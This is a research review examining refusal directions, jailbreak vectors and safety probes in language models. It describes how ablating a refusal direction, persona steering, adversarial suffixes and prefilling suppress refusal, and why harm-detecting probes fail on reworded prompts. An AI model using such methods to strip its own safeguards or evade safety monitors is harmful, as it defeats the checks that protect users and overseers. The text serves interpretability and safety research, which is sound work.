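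This procedure picks a direction for its effect on refusal, not for how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts. Because the direction is chosen using the validation prompts, it is bound to affect refusal on them, so the test prompts are needed to show whether the effect generalizes.

### Ablating and adding the direction

To ablate the direction, Arditi and colleagues scaled it to length 1, written r̂, and removed each activation's component along it:

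x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

They ablated the direction at every layer and every token, so no part of the model could use it. On Llama-3 8B, refusal of harmful requests fell from 95% to 1%. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier, rated 97% of the answers safe before ablation and 15% after. At least 14% of the ablated model's answers therefore contained neither a stock refusal phrase nor content the classifier flagged as harmful. For example, an ablated Llama-3 70B replied that the Earth is round when asked for proof that it is flat.

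In the opposite test, they added r to the activations at the layer it came from. Models then refused ordinary Alpaca requests. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Subtracting r also reduced refusal on Llama-3 8B to 1%, but it damaged harmless answers more than ablation did. Harmless activations already have a low component along the direction, so subtraction pushes them well outside their usual range. The model's prediction error on its own earlier replies to harmless requests rose from 0.195 to 0.441 with subtraction, but only to 0.213 with ablation. Ablation is therefore the cleaner test of whether refusal depends on the direction.

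Ablating the refusal direction also does more than block stock phrases, since an ablated Llama-3 8B could still repeat a standard refusal sentence when Arditi and colleagues asked it to.

Scores on general benchmarks fell by less than 1% on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, where accuracy fell 1.0 to 5.9 points across all 13 models. Many of its questions concern conspiracy theories, stereotypes and misinformation, so the direction may affect how models handle sensitive subjects as well as whether they refuse.

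Arditi and colleagues conclude that the direction is both necessary and sufficient for refusal, but their results with system prompts (a developer's standing instructions, placed before a conversation) complicate the claim that it is necessary. With the direction ablated and no system prompt, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 HarmBench requests. Adding its default system prompt, which tells the model to avoid harmful content, reduced this to 22.6%. For Llama-2 70B, the rate fell from 62.9% to 4.4%. Qwen 7B showed no such drop, even with Llama-2's system prompt. Some models can evidently still avoid harmful answers without the direction when explicitly instructed to.

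### What else separates the two sets

Arditi and colleagues list five random prompts from each training set. The harmful ones ask for help with breaking into a building, assaulting someone, running a phishing scam, writing a virus and cheating on an exam. The harmless ones ask the model to parse a sentence, make another sentence negative, describe two benefits of college, write a Memorial Day speech and say how much sleep people need.

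Besides harm, the most obvious difference is topic, since the harmful set is about crime and misconduct and the harmless set is mostly schoolwork and general knowledge. Three of the five harmful prompts contain the words "how to", and none of the harmless ones do. The harmful examples average 13 words and the harmless ones 10, although five prompts per set are too few to show that the full sets differ in length. The sets also come from different collections, so any wording peculiar to Alpaca is a clue that a prompt is harmless.

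The two sets of prompts also differ in how the model responds, since it refuses nearly all the harmful ones and answers nearly all the harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues read activations at the template tokens, so their difference of means could reflect the coming refusal, the harm in the request or both, even if the prompts matched perfectly in topic, phrasing and length.

It helps to use data in which harm and the suspected confound don't always go together. Adding more prompts of the same kind only measures the same mixture more precisely. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026) propose a method that relies on such varied data in *Do You CARE to Generalize?* They label each prompt by its context, such as its style or source, then fit one direction shared by all contexts and a separate correction for each. For harmful requests, the two contexts are plain and wrapped prompts. They train on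 data where a prompt's style strongly predicts whether it is harmful, then weaken or reverse that link in the test data. Across their tasks, the method identified concepts more accurately under such shifts than a simple difference of means did.

The method couldn't separate a prompt's harmfulness from its source in the standard contrast, because every harmful prompt there comes from a safety benchmark and every harmless one from Alpaca. Karlekar and colleagues also warn that a direction can fail on new prompts even without confounding, since a model may encode the same concept differently in different contexts.

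### Which conclusions survive

The claim that the direction controls refusal holds despite these confounds, because it rests on the effects of ablating and adding the vector. Even if the vector partly encodes topic and phrasing, removing it nearly eliminated refusal on a benchmark that was not used to compute or select it.

The claim covers the whole vector, but perhaps only part of the vector causes refusal. The KL check was meant to exclude directions that disturb other behaviour, but it used only Alpaca prompts. If the vector included a component for crime as a topic, ablating that component would hardly change the model's answer to a grammar exercise, so the check would miss it. A better check would use harmless questions about crime.

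The refusal direction doesn't necessarily represent harm. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what it means, and suggest that it could stand for "harm" or "danger", or have no simple interpretation. The refusals it induces don't settle the question. With the direction added, Gemma mentioned danger in its answer about yoga, which would fit a harm direction, but it also called a request for a list of verbs illegal and unethical. It may just have been using its usual wording for a refusal.

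A more informative test used base models, which have not been trained to refuse. In four of them, activations on harmful prompts had a high cosine similarity with the refusal direction from the corresponding chat model, and activations on harmless prompts had a low one. This is good evidence that refusal training uses a distinction the model had already learned. That distinction could be between harmful and harmless requests, or between topics, such as crime and grammar exercises. The experiment used the same kinds of prompts, so it doesn't show which of these the direction reflects.

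Zhao and colleagues try to separate harm from refusal by reading them at different tokens. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) follows their method, taking a harm direction from the last instruction token and a refusal direction from the last template token. Both directions come from contrasting harmful and harmless prompts, and their readings rose and fell together. On the refusal direction, 99% of benign prompts scored below 3.44. Requests that the model answered averaged between 2.5 and 3.1, and those it refused averaged between 6.3 and 8.3. Either the model refuses according to how harmful a request seems, or the two directions mix harm and refusal in much the same way. Reading them at different tokens isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

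The procedure looks only for the best single vector, so its result doesn't show that a model has only one refusal direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds different directions for different kinds of refusal.

### The adversarial suffix

Jailbreaks might work by suppressing this direction. Arditi and colleagues tested this with one jailbreak on one small model, Qwen 1.8B. They used the GCG program to generate 100 meaningless strings and selected one that worked on a wide range of harmful requests. They then took 128 harmful requests that the model normally refused and ran each one alone, with this adversarial string appended, and with a random string of the same length appended. The random strings control for the effect of adding gibberish.

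At the last token, activations aligned strongly with the refusal direction on plain harmful requests and on the same requests with a random string attached. With the adversarial string, the alignment dropped to about the level of harmless requests. Arditi and colleagues traced part of the drop to the eight attention heads that contribute most to the direction. These heads normally attend to the request, but their attention shifted toward the adversarial string when it was attached.

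The random strings rule out length and gibberish as explanations for the drop, but they don't show that the drop causes the jailbreak to succeed. GCG selects strings that make the model begin by agreeing, and activation along a direction that tracks refusal should be low whenever a model is about to agree, whatever the cause. A stronger test would be to restore the activation along that direction while the string is present and check whether refusal returns. Attaching the string to harmless requests would also show whether it lowers the activation on every prompt, although activation on harmless requests is already low and may not be able to fall much further.

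Arditi and colleagues note that Zou and colleagues had instead found that adversarial suffixes left the model's representation of harmfulness largely unchanged. Both findings could be right if the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately.

The suffix result also doesn't extend to all jailbreaks, because prefilling works without changing any activations on the prompt tokens. Prefilling could still work by lowering the component along the refusal direction on the answer tokens.

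### The same contrast in 2026

*Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) applies the contrast to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It compares 100 harmful prompts from the four benchmarks that Arditi and colleagues used with 100 prompts from Alpaca, and tests the result on 100 held-out requests from JailbreakBench. Without intervention, the model refuses every harmful prompt in the training and test sets, so any harmful answer after an intervention is a change. But this also ties harm even more tightly to refusal in the data used to find the direction. The paper replaces phrase matching with a safety classifier, because stock phrases proved less reliable as signs of refusal in reasoning models.

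*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) avoids the difference in source by taking both groups of prompts from a single safety dataset, BeaverTails, and dividing them by whether the model refused. It then checks the resulting direction by adding it to prompts the model had answered and removing it from prompts the model had refused. The name "refusal direction" is more accurate here, because the groups differ by definition in refusal. They probably still differ in harm, since a model is more likely to refuse more harmful requests.

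Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, kept the original prompt sets and selection procedure, and described the direction as a "tractable proxy". They checked it against behaviour that was not used to select it. They took steering vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness, and measured how closely each aligned with the refusal direction and how much each changed the success of a forced-opening attack. On five of six models, the correlation between the two measures was between −0.92 and −0.95, so vectors pointing towards refusal made the attack less successful. On the smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, it was 0.15. Removing each vector's component along the refusal direction consistently reduced its effect on attack success.

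These results support the claim that the direction controls refusal, and extend it to prompts that contain a jailbreak. They don't show that the forced opening itself works by suppressing the direction, because the steering was a separate change added to the attack.

Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, give the strongest reason to doubt that every loss of refusal comes from a change along the refusal direction. They computed the refusal direction from 450 AdvBench and 450 Alpaca prompts, and before relying on it, they confirmed that adding it made models refuse benign requests. They also extracted a direction for a compliant persona and steered Llama-3.1-8B along it on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a separate benchmark. Refusal fell from 97.4% to 1.6%, although 56.2% of the answers were incoherent or leaked only part of the harmful content.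 The persona direction had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction, so about 3% of its squared length lay along the refusal direction.

Adding the refusal direction raised refusal to only 2.6% at layer 14 but to 42.8% at layer 22. Removing the persona direction at layer 22 restored refusal to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left it at 1.6%. Zhong and Li emphasise a higher figure, 96.8%, from removing the persona direction at layer 20. But they had added the direction at that same layer, so removing it there largely cancels the steering and provides little evidence about how the model works.

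The experiment shows that a change mostly outside the refusal direction can stop a model from refusing. That change may still reduce activation along the refusal direction in later layers, which would help explain why adding the direction back worked better at layer 22 than at layer 14. The cosine at layer 20 doesn't rule this out. Measuring activation along the refusal direction at each later layer, with and without the persona steering, would show whether it happens.

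## Probes tested on harmless rewrites of harmful prompts

Probes are usually trained on harmful requests from a safety benchmark and harmless ones from Alpaca. Such a probe can score well without detecting harm, because topic and phrasing also predict the label. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) measured how much probes depend on these cues by testing them on harmful prompts rewritten as harmless ones with the same grammar and length. Probes trained on the original prompts still flagged most of the rewrites as harmful.

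### From one dataset to another

Wang and colleagues read the model's last-layer activation at the last token of each prompt. Their probe was a support vector machine, a standard classifier that places its boundary where the gap between two groups is widest. They trained each probe on one harmful and one harmless dataset, held back a fifth of the prompts for testing, and repeated this on models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families. Accuracy on the held-back prompts was above 98% in every case.

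They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca, and the harmful ones from BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. For testing, the harmless prompts came from Dolly, another collection of everyday instructions, and the harmful ones from HarmBench and AdvBench. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three of the 14 probes.

| Model | Harmful training set | Held-back prompts | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench (harmful) | AdvBench (harmful) |
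|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

Each new test set contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on AdvBench is the share of its requests that the probe flagged. The probe on Llama-3.1-70B flagged 0.4%. These figures depend on the probe's cutoff, because harmful requests from a new dataset could score higher than every harmless one and still fall below the cutoff. AUROC doesn't depend on the cutoff, so it would have shown whether the probes could no longer rank harmful prompts above harmless ones or just had the cutoff in the wrong place.

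The phrasing of prompts as questions or commands may explain part of the sharp drop in accuracy, though Wang and colleagues do not test this. BeaverTailsEval and ForbiddenQuestions consist largely of questions, whereas Alpaca and AdvBench consist largely of commands. A probe that learned to tell questions from commands would do well on the training datasets but classify most of AdvBench as harmless.

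A probe that reads the last token can use punctuation to help tell harmful prompts from harmless ones. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) estimates its directions from prompts in which 84% of the harmful instructions end in a word rather than punctuation, against 19% of the harmless ones. With equal numbers of each, a classifier that called an instruction harmful whenever it ended in a word would be right about 82% of the time.

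Wang and colleagues also trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count words and short phrases and use no activations. Within a dataset pair, these classifiers were between 84% and 100% accurate, mostly above 95%. A probe's 98% accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it has found anything deeper than vocabulary, although the probe doesn't necessarily use the same words as the classifiers.

Other datasets have the same weakness. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) found that word patterns alone detect toxicity and jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) found that word counts separate the two classes in 14 public safety datasets with an AUROC of 0.70 to 1.00.

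*Latent Safety Probes* (2026) reports contrary evidence. Its probes beat a word-count baseline by at least 10 points in most comparisons, and replacing words with synonyms lowered their AUROC by only 0.7 points. However, the synonym test covered only 820 of 4,000 prompts and kept the sentence structure unchanged, so it is weak evidence about the effect of phrasing. Prompt length is also a problem, since a classifier given only length reached an AUROC of 0.995 in one scenario.

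### The same sentence with harmless content

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in each harmful prompt and keep everything else. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They told GPT-4o to choose substitutes that looked or sounded like the originals and to keep the same number of words in each phrase. GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites, changing their structure but not their meaning. The probes in this table used Alpaca as their harmless training set, and the figures are again accuracy in per cent.

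| Model | Harmful dataset | Original prompts | Harmless rewrites | Paraphrased rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 20.6 | 96.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3 | 21.0 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0 | 24.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5 | 26.4 | 99.8 |

The rewrites are harmless, so accuracy on them is the share that the probe correctly classed as harmless. The fall from 99.5% to 20.6% means that the probe wrongly flagged 79.4% of the rewrites as harmful. Across all the models and datasets in this experiment, probes flagged between 63% and 92% of the rewrites. Wang and colleagues' caption can mislead, because its claim that probes "maintain high accuracy on cleaned malicious content" makes sense only if the rewrites still count as malicious.

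Some of those errors may come from the rewritten prompts. GPT-4o may have left a few of them partly harmful, and phrases like "make a bread" are odd English that a paraphrase would tend to smooth out. Neither problem seems big enough to explain a false-alarm rate near 80%, which suggests that these probes depend heavily on how the harmful datasets phrase their requests.

It is hard to tell how heavily the probe relies on phrasing, because Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the harmful requests. On Llama with AdvBench, the probe flagged nearly all the harmful requests in their original phrasing, 79% of harmless requests in that phrasing, and 4% of harmless requests in new phrasing. The harmful words have some effect, since replacing them cut the share flagged by about 20 points. If the probe had also missed paraphrased harmful requests, phrasing would explain nearly all of its success.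 If it had caught them, it would have been using harmful content too, and flagging harmless requests mainly when their phrasing resembled AdvBench.

The choice of classifier and layer made little difference. With Gemma-3-4B, the accuracy of logistic regression and a small neural network also fell to between 23% and 30% on rewrites. Probes on the first, middle and last layers all did well within a dataset and badly outside it. On Llama-3.1-8B, a probe on the first layer reached 97.9% accuracy, though by then only one attention step has carried information from the rest of the prompt to the last token.

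### XSTest and alarming vocabulary

The rewrites keep a harmful prompt's structure and remove its dangerous words. The 250 safe prompts in XSTest instead use dangerous-sounding words in harmless requests. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80% of these safe prompts, and the researchers take this as evidence that probes also respond to trigger words.

Other researchers get much lower rates. When Kwon trained a probe on AdvBench, it flagged only 12% of the safe XSTest prompts, and Kwon concluded that it was detecting harm rather than violent vocabulary. Adding a second harmful dataset, MaliciousInstruct, to the training data raised that rate to 64%. But the second probe separated XSTest's unsafe prompts from its safe ones about as well as the first, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.79. The extra data had raised the scores of both groups, so many more safe prompts scored above the same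 cutoff.

Kwon's first probe gave harmful AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but it gave the unsafe XSTest prompts, which are phrased differently, an average of only 0.49. A low false-alarm rate on XSTest can therefore mean only that the probe gives all XSTest prompts low scores, including the unsafe ones.

In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca for five models, with cutoffs chosen to catch about 95% of AdvBench requests. The probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe XSTest prompts. Two classifiers trained the same way, but using only counts of words or short letter sequences, flagged 4.8% and 0.8%. Flagging few safe prompts is therefore poor evidence that a probe detects more than wording. XSTest is more informative when researchers also report results on its unsafe prompts, preferably as an AUROC.

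### Errors in the probe and knowledge in the model

Wang and colleagues conclude that probes learn superficial patterns instead of harmfulness, and the evidence is good for probes trained on these datasets. It does not show that the models themselves have no representation of harm. Training rewards a probe only for separating the examples it receives. If phrasing and harm both separate them, the probe can learn phrasing even when part of the activation tracks harm perfectly, as in the earlier two-coordinate example.

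Wang and colleagues don't draw that mistaken conclusion, and one of their tests counts against it. They asked Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B directly whether each prompt was malicious. The models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench, so they can judge harm, at least when asked.

This test used the original datasets, where word counts also do well. The harmless rewrites would have been a harder and fairer test. A model might also judge whether a request is harmful only when the prompt asks it to. If so, the activations that the probes read might contain less of that judgement, because they came from prompts that didn't ask.

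Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Harmful prompts and their harmless rewrites landed close together. The researchers infer that a prompt's structure influences the activations more than its meaning does. They may be right, but a plot of the largest variations can easily leave out a smaller one that reliably tracks harm.

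### Training on matched pairs

A fairer way to look for a representation of harm is to train the probe on matched pairs as well as testing it on them, so that phrasing and topic no longer predict the label. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) follows this reasoning in computing its directions from JailbreakBench, whose 100 harmful and 100 harmless goals form pairs on the same topics. It credits the subtraction within each pair with cancelling the topic. For an average, though, subtracting pair by pair changes nothing:

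[(x₁ − y₁) + … + (xₙ − yₙ)]/n = (x₁ + … + xₙ)/n − (y₁ + … + yₙ)/n

The right-hand side is the ordinary difference of means over the same prompts. The topic cancels because both groups cover the same topics, so shuffling the pairs would not affect this.

Schwarz compared unmatched and matched training most directly. The main test set has 70 pairs, each with a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic and in a similar form. The probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca had an AUROC of at least 0.996 on their original task, but between 0.701 and 0.860 on the pairs. At their original cutoffs, they flagged 69% to 99% of the legitimate requests as harmful, which agrees with Wang and colleagues' result.

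Although their cutoffs were useless on the new prompts, the activation probes still scored the harmful request above its harmless rewrite in 83% to 93% of pairs. The word-count classifier trained on the same data dropped to an AUROC of 0.535, hardly better than guessing. The probes had evidently learned something about harm that word counts did not capture.

When Schwarz trained probes on the matched pairs, using three of the models, AUROC on held-out pairs rose to between 0.980 and 0.995. Probes trained on the 70 pairs also reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other sets of pairs. These scores don't clearly show that the models represent harm, because a classifier trained on word counts from the same 70 pairs reached 0.955. The pairs must still differ systematically in vocabulary. An automated judge also found the phrasing well matched in only 72% of them.

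Matching may not be the only remedy. Schwarz fitted another type of probe to about 3,000 requests from 43 harmful and harmless categories, adjusting for how activations normally vary. The probe reached 0.945 to 0.974 without training on the pairs. Schwarz also changed the prompt format and the method of combining tokens, so the improvement has several possible causes.

Wu and Wei tried hardest to remove the vocabulary cue. They had Claude write about 520,000 pairs, each with a harmful request and a harmless twin that kept as many of its words as possible. In one pair, the harmful request asks which printer makes passable "twenty pound" notes, and the harmless twin changes "twenty pound" to "stage money". As Claude wrote, a program tracked words that kept appearing on one side so that later pairs could use them on the other. Some imbalance remained even after corrections. The word "never"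 appeared only on the harmful side in 7,377 more pairs than it appeared only on the harmless side, a difference of just 1.4% of all pairs.

Probes trained on these pairs could still tell harmful prompts from their harmless rewrites. To reach an AUROC of 0.95 on unseen pairs, probes needed about 19,000 labelled prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and about 790 on Qwen2.5-72B. On the two smallest models, they did not reach it even with a million. An AUROC of 0.90 took about 920 labels on the 7B model, whereas the same kind of probe needed only 32 labels to reach that level on half of the 14 public datasets. The cues in ordinary datasets are evidently much easier to learn than the difference between a harmful prompt and its harmless rewrite.

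This is the best evidence here that models represent something close to harm, and since Wu and Wei used base models, the representation seems to exist before refusal training. Combinations of words could still account for some of the performance. But a probe that detected only vocabulary probably wouldn't need so many fewer labels on a bigger model, since both models are given the same words.

*The Illusion of Intent* also reports gains from paired training, in a small pilot. More strikingly, it found that the AUROC of ordinary probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10, far worse than guessing, after telltale words were removed. The probes ranked nearly all the harmless prompts above the harmful ones, so the edited prompts must still have differed systematically. Reliance on those words explains part of this result, and the editing itself may explain another part.

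A probe's success at detecting harm doesn't show that the model represents harm in only one direction. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) finds directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, using 100 examples of each kind. At the same layer, the direction found from the last token is nearly perpendicular to the one found by taking the maximum over all tokens, and removing the first leaves the second almost intact. If an experimenter ablated one of these directions and the model still refused, the refusals could depend on harm as represented by the other.

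## The same request with and without a jailbreak

Comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones shows how a model treats requests without a jailbreak. To see what a jailbreak changes, researchers can run the same harmful request with and without one, then subtract the plain prompt's activation from the jailbroken prompt's. Both prompts have the same topic. Ball and colleagues used this design in June 2024 to test whether different jailbreaks work through the same internal mechanism, using 24 jailbreak types on one model, Vicuna 13B. Their updated version, published in March 2026 at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, covers 26 types and seven models. It also drops two of the earlier analyses, one of which is directly relevant to the conclusion that diverse jailbreaks "may exploit a common internal mechanism".

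### Building a jailbreak vector

Most of the wrappers and the 352 harmful requests come from Wei and colleagues. Ball and colleagues added several wrappers, including translation into Italian, splitting a request into pieces, and two kinds of adversarial suffix. Their main analysis uses four older chat models that are easy to jailbreak: Vicuna 13B, Vicuna 7B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. They ran 25 of the 26 wrappers on these models and used the last, a combination of several techniques, only on three Llama models that resist most of the others.

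Let pᵢ be the activation for plain request i, and wᵢ the activation for the same request in a given wrapper. The jailbreak vector for that wrapper is

v = [(w₁ − p₁) + … + (wₙ − pₙ)]/n

Ball and colleagues read both activations at the tag that closes the instruction, in a middle layer. They used 282 requests to build the vectors and kept 70 for testing. Each vector can also be written as the average wrapped activation minus the average plain one. All vectors on a given model share the same plain average, so only the wrapped average changes with the wrapper.

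They built vectors only for jailbreak types that worked, reasoning that a vector means little for a jailbreak that fails. That left 13 types on each Vicuna model, 12 on Qwen and 14 on MPT. The threshold for working was fairly low, since one type on Vicuna 13B succeeded on only 26% of requests. The 282 training requests and 70 test requests add up to all 352, so each vector evidently averages over requests where the wrapper failed as well as those where it succeeded.

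### Clusters and cosines

The 2024 version began by plotting the individual differences, w − p, with principal component analysis. Differences from the same jailbreak type clustered together. Personas formed one larger group, with fictional settings nearby, and rules about style formed another. The published version leaves this analysis out. The clustering was weak evidence about mechanisms because all the prompts of one type contain nearly the same wrapper text. Their activations would probably cluster even if that text had no effect on refusal.

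The cosines between vectors seem more informative. In 2024 they mostly fell between 0.4 and 0.6. In the published version they are all positive, averaging 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. For vectors with d entries, *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) treats any cosine above 2/√d as more than chance. With 4,096 entries, that threshold is about 0.03, so cosines near 0.5 look far above chance.

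But that threshold is for directions drawn independently, and jailbreak vectors all subtract the same b. Take two wrappers with averages a₁ and a₂, and suppose that a₁, a₂ and b are at right angles to one another and all have length L. The dot product of the two jailbreak vectors is

(a₁ − b) · (a₂ − b) = a₁ · a₂ − a₁ · b − a₂ · b + b · b

The first three terms are zero and the last is L². Each vector has length √2 L, so the cosine is L²/(2L²), or 0.5. The two wrappers share nothing in this example, so the similarity comes entirely from subtracting the same baseline.

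Real activations are not at right angles, but the same result holds if the three averages are equally far from one another. They then form an equilateral triangle, and the two jailbreak vectors are the sides that meet at b, at an angle of 60°, which has a cosine of 0.5. A cosine of 0.5 between vectors of equal length therefore means only that the two sets of wrapped prompts are as far from each other as each is from the plain prompts. At 0.66, the highest of the four model averages, they would be about 18% closer to each other than to the plain prompts. The wrappers would then share something, but it could be their length, their instructions about style, or the mere presence of text around the request.

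How much the baseline contributes depends on how far the wrapped averages are from b and from one another, and Ball and colleagues do not report these distances. If the averages are much farther from one another than from b, the shared subtraction alone produces a cosine well below 0.5, and the observed values would need some other explanation.

Ball and colleagues did check for another artefact. Transformer activations tend to lie in a narrow cone, which can make unrelated vectors look alike. They therefore compared the jailbreak vectors with one derived from 203 pairs of happy and sad statements and one derived from translating requests into Italian, which rarely works as a jailbreak. The jailbreak vectors were more similar to one another than to the Italian vector, and least similar to the happiness vector, although the gap was smaller on MPT. This is good evidence that the cone doesn't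 fully explain the similarity among jailbreak vectors.

The happiness vector can't be used to test for the shared baseline, because it is computed without subtracting b. The Italian vector is computed by subtracting b, so its lower similarity is some evidence that the baseline isn't the only source of similarity. But this test is lenient, because a translation keeps the meaning of the request and adds no instructions, so the Italian average may lie close to b. The subtraction would then cancel most of what b contributes and leave mainly the difference between the two languages.

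A similar problem arises with speech models. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) compares directions for different emotions, built from recordings of ten speakers. When each direction was built from different speakers, about a third of the apparent similarity between emotions disappeared. Building each jailbreak vector from different requests would remove similarity that comes from particular requests. It would not remove similarity that comes from the baseline, because two large samples of plain harmful requests should have almost the same average.

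### Subtracting one type's vector from another type's prompts

For each jailbreak type, Ball and colleagues took 20 successful jailbreaks that they had not used to build that type's vector. They scaled all the vectors to the same length, subtracted them one at a time while the model ran, and counted how many of the jailbreaks still worked. They repeated this with a random vector of that length. The table gives the average percentage of jailbreaks that still worked. Its middle column comes from a later experiment on harmfulness.

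| Model | Jailbreak vectors | Jailbreak vectors with harmfulness removed | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2.3 | 48.0 | 66.2 |
| Vicuna 7B | 2.4 | 39.7 | 56.5 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0.1 | 29.6 | 61.3 |
| MPT 7B | 4.5 | 6.6 | 71.4 |

Almost every jailbreak vector stopped almost every type of jailbreak. Even the vector for GCG, whose suffixes are gibberish, stopped every jailbreak on the three models where Ball and colleagues tested it. The least effective vectors left at most 14% of jailbreaks working on average. Results were similar on the Llama models, although each had at most 50 jailbreaks to test.

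Steering also worked in reverse. When Ball and colleagues added the vectors to plain harmful requests, the models gave harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of them, depending on the model and the vector. With a random vector, the figure was between 0% and 19%.

The steering experiments on jailbreaks show that the vectors contain something that affects refusal. No cosine could establish this, because a cosine describes where averages lie, and two vectors can be very similar without either affecting refusal. Conversely, *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a vector that changed a model's behaviour on a new dataset although it aligned with none of the vectors from other datasets.

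Even if a jailbreak vector from one wrapper also works against another, that doesn't show that the two wrappers share a mechanism. Subtracting a − b removes a, the wrapper's average, and adds b, the average of plain requests that the model nearly always refuses. Subtracting any jailbreak vector therefore pushes activations toward those of refused requests, whichever wrapper the vector came from. If one wrapper hides the harm in a request and another leaves the harm visible but blocks the refusal, adding enough of b could undo both.

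The Italian vector can be used to check this, and the 2024 version steered with it. Averaged over 12 jailbreak types on Vicuna 13B, subtracting the Italian vector left 38% of jailbreaks working, against 79% for a random vector. Ball and colleagues had included it as a second measure of noise, reasoning that a translation with a 3.7% success rate had no jailbreak effect to reverse. But it stopped about three times as many jailbreaks as the random vector, so something in it restores refusal without coming from a working jailbreak. The added baseline is an obvious candidate, but it can't explain the full effect of the jailbreak vectors, because even the least effective one in the same experiment left only 13% working. The published version still uses the Italian vector for the cosines but no longer steers with it.

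On Vicuna 13B, a vector built mostly from failed jailbreaks restored refusal as well as one built almost entirely from successful ones. The persona jailbreak AIM succeeded on 97% of requests, and subtracting its vector left 3.9% of jailbreaks working. A wrapper that demands answers in a data format succeeded on only 26%, and subtracting its vector left 3.1% working. The formatting wrapper may move every request toward compliance, but only some far enough for the model to comply. Or the vector's effect may have little to do with whether its wrapper works.

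In the 2024 version, Vicuna 13B still answered plain harmless questions when Ball and colleagues subtracted the vectors, so the steering did not simply make it refuse everything. They did not test harmless questions inside the wrappers, which would have shown whether the steered model refuses anything that looks like a jailbreak. With steering, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by at most 2.8 points on the Vicuna models and MPT but by 16 points on Qwen, where steering stopped nearly every jailbreak.

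### What a random vector controls for

The random vector measures how many jailbreaks fail through disturbance alone, but a failed jailbreak isn't necessarily a refusal. On Vicuna 13B, the random vector reduced the success rate of one jailbreak type, distractor tasks, to 0% because the model produced only a line break. Without that type, the average success rate with the random vector would be 72% instead of 66%.

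A single random vector is also an unreliable baseline. In the 2024 version, 70% of the same distractor jailbreaks still worked on the same model after steering with a random vector. The difference may come from which vector was drawn, the sample of 20 prompts or the steering method. The first version steered only the tokens after the instruction, while the later version steered every token. Averaging over many random vectors would make the comparison more reliable.

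A more basic weakness is that random vectors don't resemble anything a model computes. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) found that a random vector of the same length as its steering vector for anger had little effect on GPT-2-XL, an early language model. A vector built from a string of random characters, scaled to a comparable length, made the model's output ungrammatical. Vectors derived from text can evidently have much larger effects than random ones even when the text is meaningless, so outperforming a random vector is a weak test for a jailbreak vector.

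*SteerCheck* (2026) describes a random vector of the usual kind as one that "preserves nothing but scale" and proposes two stricter controls. One draws random directions from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. The other keeps the original pairs but flips the sign of each difference at random before averaging:

(ε₁d₁ + … + εₙdₙ)/n, with each ε equal to 1 or −1

Here dᵢ is the difference within pair i. If the differences vary a lot, the flips cancel what they have in common. The flips suit jailbreak vectors less well, because every pair for a given jailbreak type adds much the same wrapper text, so the differences may be very consistent. If the differences were identical, the flips would leave a smaller copy of the original vector or its reverse, and scaling that up would restore the original vector or its reverse at full size. *SteerCheck* warns that such controls can stay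 aligned with the direction they are supposed to test.

A better control for jailbreaks would be a vector from a wrapper that adds similar text without making the model comply. The Italian vector partly meets this standard, but it adds no text.

### Harmfulness under jailbreaks that work

The second part of the paper proposes a possible shared mechanism, which is that jailbreaks weaken the model's internal signal of harm. Ball and colleagues built a harmfulness direction from the original requests and ChatGPT's harmless rewrites of them, then measured its cosine similarity with the activation at the end of the instruction. The similarity was clearly lower for most of the successful jailbreaks than for the plain requests. The drop was largest on Vicuna 13B and much smaller on MPT.

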